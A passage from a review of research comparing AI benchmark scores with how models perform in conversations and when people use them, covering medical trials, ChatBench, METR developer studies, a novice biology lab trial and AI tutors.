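The experimenters also put the original request, the proposed change and the decision into a single message. Accuracy fell by 5.7 and 7.5 points compared with a message that stated only the final request, almost the same losses as in conversation. Models therefore seem to have trouble working out which instructions still apply, even when they can read everything at once. A static test that included such messages could measure this weakness quite well.

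The losses can be larger when agents work with tools. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that accuracy was up to about 30% lower when requests changed than when agents received a single request. On SWE-bench programming tasks, several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls and ran out of time.

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) also turned SWE-bench tasks into conversations, but its results so far cover only 11 tasks and one agent, running on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simulated user played one of three roles based on records of real programmers. The nitpicker makes small, exact corrections, the mind changer switches to a different approach, and the vague requester leaves most decisions to the agent.

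| | Original task | Nitpicker | Mind changer | Vague requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (of 11) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs that broke working code | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Conversation didn't lower the number of solved tasks, perhaps because the simulated user could see the correct solution and steer the agent toward it. But the agent broke working code in about twice as many runs. In one task, the agent correctly fixed a bug by changing a single line when given the original description. When a simulated user who made vague requests asked whether the repair would handle every other case too, the agent rewrote much of the file. The rewrite fixed the bug but made 10 of 13 previously passing tests fail.

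The agent solved three tasks from the original descriptions and three with the vague requester, but it solved only one task both ways. With a single run per task, much of this could be luck. Brehme and colleagues also tested only one agent, so their results can't show whether agents would rank the same in both conditions.

### Advice to someone who acts on it

In the tests so far, the AI system does the work itself. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models as assistants on smart glasses, which see what the wearer sees but can only give advice. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the wearer in a simulated building, following the advice, moving objects and replying to the assistant. At the end, the software checked whether everything was where it should be. The simulated wearer completed all the tasks with perfect advice and none without advice, so a failure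 is probably due to the assistant.

To make the static version of the 120 tasks, the experimenters stopped a recording of each task just before the assistant had to answer or decide something, and asked one question about it. Eight models took both versions. The table shows their average results for each category of 20 tasks.

| Category | What the assistant does | Fixed question | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
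| Decision | Helps with a choice, such as the cheaper of two offers | 65% | 61% |
| Finding | Remembers where objects went | 47% | 26% |
| Accessibility | Describes the scene to a blind wearer | 53% | 31% |
| Planning | Schedules work under limits of time or equipment | 48% | 19% |
| Guidance | Leads the wearer through a task step by step | 44% | 13% |
| Prevention | Warns before the wearer makes a mistake | 68% | 28% |
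| All tasks | | 54% | 30% |

The gap is small for decisions, which often need only one good judgment, and largest for warnings. In one task, the wearer is about to put bread dough into the oven without first cutting an X into the top. The static version stops at that moment and the assistant is asked whether to interrupt, which is a strong hint that something may be wrong. In the interactive version, the assistant has to notice the problem in time without being asked, after watching many steps that were fine.

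But the two versions are less alike than in the split conversations. A static guidance question requires only the next useful instruction, while the interaction requires the whole job to be done correctly. An assistant that gave every instruction as well as it answered the static question would still do worse in the interaction, because it would have more chances to fail. The scoring also differs, since a language model judged the static answers. The overall gap of 24 points therefore combines the effects of interaction and a longer task.

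Wang, Wen and colleagues report that models solved many tasks in only one of the two forms, some only as fixed questions and others only as interactions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 15 of the 20 prevention questions correctly but succeeded in only 3 of the interactions, so it solved at least 12 tasks only as fixed questions. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 14 of the decision questions correctly and succeeded in 17 of the interactions, so it solved at least 3 tasks only as interactions. Interaction may have helped because a live assistant can ask for a better view. Models asked the wearer to look around the room or turn a package over to show its label, without being told to do so.

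Fable 5.1 came first in both versions, but its success rate fell from 62% on the fixed questions to 42% as an assistant in the interaction. Claude Opus 5 rose from fifth to second in the interaction, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from last to sixth. Most of these changes in rank depend on a handful of tasks, so they are weak evidence that the two versions rank the models differently.

### When interaction raises the score

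Splitting a request across a conversation delays information without adding any, so it has little benefit beyond giving the model extra attempts. Interaction can raise the score when it adds something new, as turning over the package does.

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 46 puzzles, each a short, odd story with a hidden explanation. No model solved any of them without asking questions. With 20 turns to ask yes-or-no questions or try an answer, the models solved between 4% and 30%. The puzzle writers had chosen stories that nobody could explain from the text alone, so the score of zero is weak evidence about the models' reasoning. But the results show that a static test can give six models the same score even when they differ greatly in how well they ask questions.

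The gains were much smaller on a more ordinary task. The models had to build a web page from an incomplete description, and after each attempt they could ask one yes-or-no question about how the page compared with the target. All six scored higher with 20 rounds than with one, but Grok-4.1-fast, which improved the most, only rose from 53.2 to 57.1. Kimi-k2 improved by less than 0.2 points.

### When only the route to the model changes

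Scores on fixed questions can change even without interaction. Testers usually send benchmark questions through an API, which lets a program query the model directly, while most people use a chatbot's website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They started a new chat for every question.

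Accuracy averaged over nine benchmarks was 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites than through the API. Some gaps were much larger, such as the 19 points GPT-5.4 Thinking lost on WinoGrande, a common-sense test that asks what an ambiguous word refers to. The experimenters tried to reproduce the websites' results by adding leaked or published copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API, but accuracy hardly changed. They could not confirm that a company's website and API run the same model, so some of the gap may reflect different models.

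The average gap was small compared with the losses in split conversations, but it still changed the rankings. The correlation between the systems' ranks on the two routes averaged 0.52. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. A lead of one or two points on a nearly solved benchmark may therefore disappear when a buyer uses the same company's chatbot, even before conversation has any effect.

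## Trials in which people ask a model for advice or answers

In most of the paired tests for language models, another model played the user. Trials with real people cost more and take longer, but they can measure both how well the model scores alone and how well people score when using it on the same tasks. The two scores can differ greatly.

### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about an illness. In 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults, who each pretended to be the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, bleeding around the brain gives a 20-year-old student a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema.

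The participant then chose which health service the patient needed, from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to that choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could fit. The participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from these four doctors' combined list.

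Participants were split at random into four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which works out to a success rate of up to about 48%.

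The models did less well at choosing the service, getting 56.3% right on their own. People using them got less than 44.2% right, about the same as the control group. Random guessing would get 20% right. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the illness was.

### Where the right answers got lost

A correct condition reached the participant's final answer only if the model mentioned it during the conversation and the participant then included it. The table shows how much was lost at each step. The trial's text gives only an upper limit for how often final answers included a correct condition, so the losses in the last column are minimums.

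| | Model alone | Model mentioned it to the user | Lost at this step | In the user's final answer | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 31% | under 34.5% | over 47% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32% | under 34.5% | over 48% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 19% | under 34.5% | over 52% |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 28% | under 34.5% | over 49% |

The loss was about 60 percentage points, of which 26 came before the model had mentioned a right condition and at least 34 came afterwards. Some participants may have thought of a right condition themselves. If so, participants kept even fewer of the model's correct suggestions than the table implies.

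The first loss happened partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never mentioned any more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In the headache scenario, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

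The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer at first and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia".

Forgetfulness explains the second loss less well, because the right condition was usually on the screen along with wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

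The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because it counted any match with the doctors' list and didn't penalize wrong conditions. A model answering alone with four conditions would have had an advantage over a person who wrote down one. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows when it started without looking it up in a scenario, but may be too frightened to describe it well.

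### Could cheaper tests have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues examined two kinds of test that developers could run without recruiting anybody. The first used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. But a model's score on the questions for a scenario was almost unrelated to how well people using that model did on the scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

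Some of this mismatch is noise, because there were only 6 questions about tinnitus and 10 about bleeding around the brain. Imprecise scores on these topics could hide a modest relationship, but they can't explain why the benchmark scores were higher than the human scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

For the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. It was given the scenario and the two questions, told to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms, and then consulted each model ten times per scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and chose the right service in 57.3%. They were also much too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

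A simulated score 10 points higher went with a human score only 2 to 3 points higher for choosing a service, and no higher for naming conditions. The simulation therefore got part of the way from the model-alone level to the human level, but it was little help in finding the scenarios where people would struggle. (Researchers have made similar comparisons for simulated customers in customer service.)

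The trial included only three models, so it is a weak test of whether rankings transfer. The models' order changed at every stage. Llama 3 did best at naming conditions on its own, Command R+ mentioned a correct condition to users most often, and people using GPT-4o named relevant conditions most often in the end. Most of these differences were small compared with the loss that all three models shared.

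### ChatBench: exam questions as conversations

Patients may not know which symptoms matter, so medicine could be an unusually hard case. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) removed that difficulty by showing participants a complete question from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and having them answer it with help from a chatbot. The full dataset has 396 questions and 7,336 conversations. The main results come from 650 people, who used either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

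The questions covered math at three levels, physics, and moral judgment. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and had to send the chatbot at least one message per question. They could not copy and paste the question. Some tried each question alone before using the chatbot, and others used it from the start.

The model-alone score predicted the results better when the researchers let the model write out a full reply. The usual method for MMLU makes the model answer with a single letter. Scores from this method differed from the person-with-model scores by 21 percentage points on average, and they were often too low. GPT-4o got 49% of the high school math questions right this way, but people using GPT-4o got 70% right. A model that has to answer with one letter cannot work through a calculation first. With full replies, the average difference fell to 10 points.

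The table compares these full replies with the results of people who went straight to the chatbot. Different people used each model, so there are two figures for people working alone.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | 78%, 81% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school math | 41%, 45% | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
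| College math | 28%, 40% | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 55%, 46% | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73%, 79% | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4o's average lead over Llama shrank from 25 points to 9 when people used the models, and to 5 among those who had first tried the question alone. The ranking of these two models still carried over, since people with GPT-4o did at least as well as people with Llama in every subject. But someone choosing between a large model and a cheap one that runs on a phone might care more about the size of the lead than the ranking.

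Unlike the Oxford participants, people in this study usually did better with a model than without one. When they answered a question a second time with the chatbot's help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. People using Llama were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, those figures were 15% and 57%.

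The model-alone score poorly predicted which questions people would get right with the model's help. Across questions, its correlation with the person-with-model score was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected a correlation of around 0.9 if the scores had differed only by chance. When the prediction also used people's accuracy without the model, the correlation rose to between 0.55 and 0.63.

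To see where errors came from, the researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. People using GPT-4o still got these questions wrong in more than 300 conversations. A language model labeled these conversations and found that GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of them, but the person submitted a different one. GPT-4o never gave a clear answer in 43% and gave a wrong one in 21%. In most of these conversations, the person's first message was not a close rewording of the question. People often asked something related but vaguer, leaving out a number that the problem needed.

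So even people who had all the facts in front of them left some out. The ban on copying probably made this worse, since retyping a long math problem is tedious. Chang and colleagues disabled copying because people with their own questions usually have no text to paste. That is a fair argument for a question about a rash, but a weaker one for homework or an error message, which people often can paste.

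ChatBench also offers a second check on simulated users. GPT-4o played the participant on questions held back for this purpose, and its scores correlated at 0.41 and 0.39 with those of real people using GPT-4o and Llama, respectively. The models' own scores when asked the questions directly correlated more strongly with people's scores, at 0.49 and 0.61. Training the simulated user on the real conversations raised its correlations to 0.63 and 0.65.

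### Doctors with and without a model

In an early trial, doctors using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, even though doctors should lose less at both steps because they know what information matters and can judge a suggested diagnosis. In that 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose, either with the usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Expert graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

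The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of physicians runs from −4 to 8 points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

Later trials have been more favorable. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thinking time.

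*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which the clinician and a customized GPT each assessed the case independently. The model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with traditional resources, 85% when the model gave its opinion first, and 82% when they gave theirs first. The model alone scored 90%, but its lead over both assisted scores could be due to chance. This design avoids much of the loss that occurs when the model depends on the clinician to think of the right question. It also makes a correct suggestion harder to overlook.

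The form of the advice matters in radiology too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians given the model's standard answer were 5.0 points more accurate than physicians without advice, and those given a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was clearly different from zero, although physicians with advice did better overall.

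People who know less about a subject can gain much more from a model's help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports on 68 students who diagnosed cases of diseases such as lupus. The top diagnosis was correct 77.5% of the time for students with a language model, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did. The students had enough training to use the model's answer, even though they often couldn't find it themselves.

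All these trials used written cases, which give doctors the relevant findings, as MMLU's medical questions do. The trials show how well doctors use a model once they have the facts, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a patient forgets to mention a symptom.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Single trials can mislead, so an average across many is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Most of the systems were not language models.

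The experiments used different scales, so the researchers expressed each difference as g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

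The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI on their own (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one in a photograph, but someone who can barely recognize fake reviews can't tell when the AI has misclassified a review.

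If this pattern holds, better models will help people more, but the gap between a model's score alone and the score of people using it will also widen. When a model improves on a task where it already beats its users, its own score rises by the full amount, while theirs rises by only part of it. ChatBench is consistent with this, since the stronger model helped people more but its score also dropped more when people used it. Benchmark gains would then overstate the gains in what people achieve with the models.

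The results for combinations also varied by type of task. The estimate was negative for tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive for tasks where they created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19). The positive estimate rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Nearly all the trials described so far involve finding a correct answer, so they may be a poor guide to writing or design.

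The same team has since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) applies it only to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The shortfall therefore persists with generative AI, but there is no good evidence that it has grown, because its confidence interval (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with the older one.

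The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the data may contain errors. They also found that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. The Oxford trial and ChatBench both recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, so people with a real stake in the answer might do better than the participants in those studies.

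### Would newer models or better conversations close the gap?

The models in the Oxford trial are now old. GPT-4o was a leading model when participants used it in 2024, but models have improved a lot since then. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether people using them would do better too. The trial's models already named a relevant condition nearly 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could add very little to that. A model would help people more if it got the facts it needed from them and made its best suggestion hard to miss.

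A newer product can also fail in a test without human users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports a test in which the tool read 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, and judged how urgently the patient needed care. It underestimated the urgency in 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was more likely to change if relatives played down the symptoms, usually toward less urgent care. A static test can therefore detect some of other people's influence on a model if its designers include those people in the cases.

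In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask users about their situation. Its first reply included a specific question in about 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for the ordinary model. In a trial with 130 people who had health questions of their own, participants found it more helpful and better suited to their situation than the ordinary model, though they had no clear preference about which to use next time. The trial did not measure whether the answers were correct.

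An earlier version asked its questions within or after long answers. Only one participant answered any of them directly, and another thought they were rhetorical. The final version put its answer in a separate column so that the questions stood out. Its success is therefore due to some mixture of training and page layout, and a benchmark would measure only the effect of the training.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) did measure accuracy, and on a much larger scale. In the study, 13,917 people in the US used the Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots. All five were based on Gemini 2.0 Flash but had different instructions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and the other two chose their own questions.

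The researchers counted an answer as correct if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one that the participant later reported receiving from a health professional. Accuracy averaged about 28% higher for the chatbots that interviewed the user. The two that asked standard questions were correct 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All the chatbots used the same underlying model, so its benchmark scores could not have predicted how much the interviews would improve accuracy.

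This supports half of the reply to the Oxford trial, namely that better conversations can recover some of what people leave out, even with an older model. But the results should be compared with the 69% of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, not the 34.5% of final answers that named one, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what participants concluded from it. The Oxford participants lost the most at that last step. The comparison is still rough, because the Oxford models suggested about two conditions rather than five, and more than one condition counted as correct. The SymptomAI results also depend on the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis, although they closely resembled the others in age, sex and weight.

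Google has also tried a chatbot in a clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians followed each conversation and stepped in to correct or supplement up to six of them, but no conversation crossed the safety limits set in advance. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot left patients better off.

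There is even less evidence on training the users. The students in the rheumatology trial did very well, and nearly all of them had used language models before, but their medical training probably mattered more than their practice with chatbots. Researchers could measure how far the gap has closed by repeating the Oxford trial with a current model that interviews the user. They could train half of the participants, and again ask everyone at the end what they think is wrong and where they would go for help.

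## Trials in which people do extended work with AI

In most of the trials described so far, people answered a question or judged a case in one short sitting. In longer work, people also have to decide when to use AI, check what it produces and fit the result into the rest of their work. Researchers have run randomized trials of such work in programming, laboratory biology and teaching.

### Experienced programmers on their own projects

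*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. The programmers with Copilot were 56% faster. But the trial was a lot like a benchmark, because the task was small, the programmers could see the tests their code had to pass, and the model's training data probably included a lot of similar code.

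Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, raised these objections and ran a trial for METR on real work. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. This order matters because a developer with AI might otherwise split one job into three and seem to get more done.

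The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer requested.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made the tasks take 19% longer. Afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, with average forecasts of 39% and 38% less time. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long, and their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

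Benchmark results at the time gave little reason to expect this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do about half of METR's hour-long test tasks, so it would have been reasonable to expect large time savings on two-hour tasks. In early results from Becker and colleagues, agents working alone on issues from some of the same projects often got the core function right but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. Unit tests for the core function would miss those omissions, but a developer would have to fix them before submitting the code.

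### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and may have used it when it did not help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and developers said that AI did worse in projects that large, sometimes editing unrelated code.

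The fourth cause was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before doing it by hand. The last cause was that the model had no access to knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, one developer knew that a particular line had to stay because older data depended on it.

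Some invented numbers show how a tool that often works can still cost an expert time. Suppose a developer spends 25 minutes on prompting, waiting and checking, and the AI code is usable 40% of the time. Usable code needs another 20 minutes of cleaning up, and otherwise the developer starts again by hand. If the task takes 60 minutes by hand, the average time with AI is

25 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 69 minutes,

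which is 15% longer. A developer who doesn't know the code might need 180 minutes by hand. The same sum then gives 141 minutes, a saving of 22%. The model's success rate is the same in both cases, so it can't tell us by itself whether the tool saves time.

The trial also contains hints of the second case. A developer who had never worked with Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when code changes, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including one of customer support, in which AI helped less experienced workers most. They expect that AI could speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code.

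The researchers found evidence against six other possible causes, including outdated models and an unfamiliar code editor, but ten more remain unclear. For instance, some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace. All of this analysis is tentative, as the researchers acknowledge, because the study had only 16 developers.

### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

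In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools. METR (2026) reports the following changes in working time, where a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
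| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Other accounts sometimes mistake the later speedup for a slowdown, perhaps because METR calls it a "speedup of -18%". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. The estimate is nearly the same size as before, but it changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

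Both of the later intervals include zero. More fundamentally, METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept others away. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

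The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most, so the true time saving is likely to be larger than the estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks held back from the trial were probably mostly of this kind. Task times were also hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

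Benchmark scores rose between the two trials, and the returning developers' results improved, as one would expect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The design is hard to fix. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but that would bring back the artificial setting it designed the first trial to avoid. It could instead assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

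### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The developers were experts who could do the work without help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead studied whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. By then, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting.

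The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. After everyone had four hours of training in using language models, half were randomly assigned to use the internet without any AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions turned off. All participants received goals and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no laboratory instructions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

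The main result was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus that laboratories commonly use. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and outside forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

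So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, and were ahead at all 22 recorded steps except finishing the DNA assembly.

Physical skill, which no written test measures, certainly mattered, though it may not fully explain the gap. The first task only required measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, and so many people failed at it that the researchers added an easier threshold on the second day. Growing cells requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text has to describe.

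AI seemed to help most with growing cells, one of the most hands-on tasks. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. They could easily get step-by-step instructions from the models, and participants could get feedback by counting how many cells were alive, then try again.

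Assembling DNA went worse, and much of the trouble arose before the lab work began. Participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments and chemicals, and the models often gave them wrong ones. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner, but they did not order the correct ones more often. Participants could have their product sequenced and get the result within a day, so they learned when something had gone wrong, but a beginner may still not know what to change. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their scores on written problems about this kind of work. Those scores therefore seem to have overstated how useful the models would be, at least for beginners, even in a part of the job that consists of reading and choosing.

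The researchers suggest that this problem does not show up in benchmarks because experts write the questions in technical language. An expert can also spot a bad answer and ask a better question. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, people who used the models more did not do clearly better at growing cells. Confidence in the models fell among people who had access to them, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

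### Three AI tutors, three different results

In the programming and biology trials, the main question was whether people finished the work, but a tutor has to leave students able to do something without it. Three papers from 2026 each report a trial of a tutor based on a language model: Google's *Teaching with Gemini*, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The table gives the tutors' effects in standard deviations.

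| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Grades 6 to 8, behind in math | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Tutor | Guided Learning in Gemini | Khanmigo from Khan Academy | A tutor built into the course |
| How students used it | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | Alone during daily practice, if they chose to | If they chose to, alongside the course |
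| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Other extra math lessons, often with software | Sections without the tutor |
| Effect | +0.26 on a math test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a math test | −0.37 in final grades |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, although the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Teachers set the goal of each lesson, wrote the first questions for Gemini, and led a discussion at the end. The researchers had asked students to use the tutor for 12 hours and were surprised that more than two thirds used it for at least that long. Students who were already good at math gained the most.

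Google tested its own product, though an outside firm ran the exams. The comparison teachers had the same day of training, but their classes kept their standard lessons and didn't get the tablets, pair work or new lesson plan that came with Gemini. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the tutor, and the report describes the whole package as the intervention.

In Tennessee, students had one-click access to the AI tutor Khanmigo for two school years but used it little. Nearly all (96%) tried it at least once, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly one- or two-word answers and clicks on suggested prompts.

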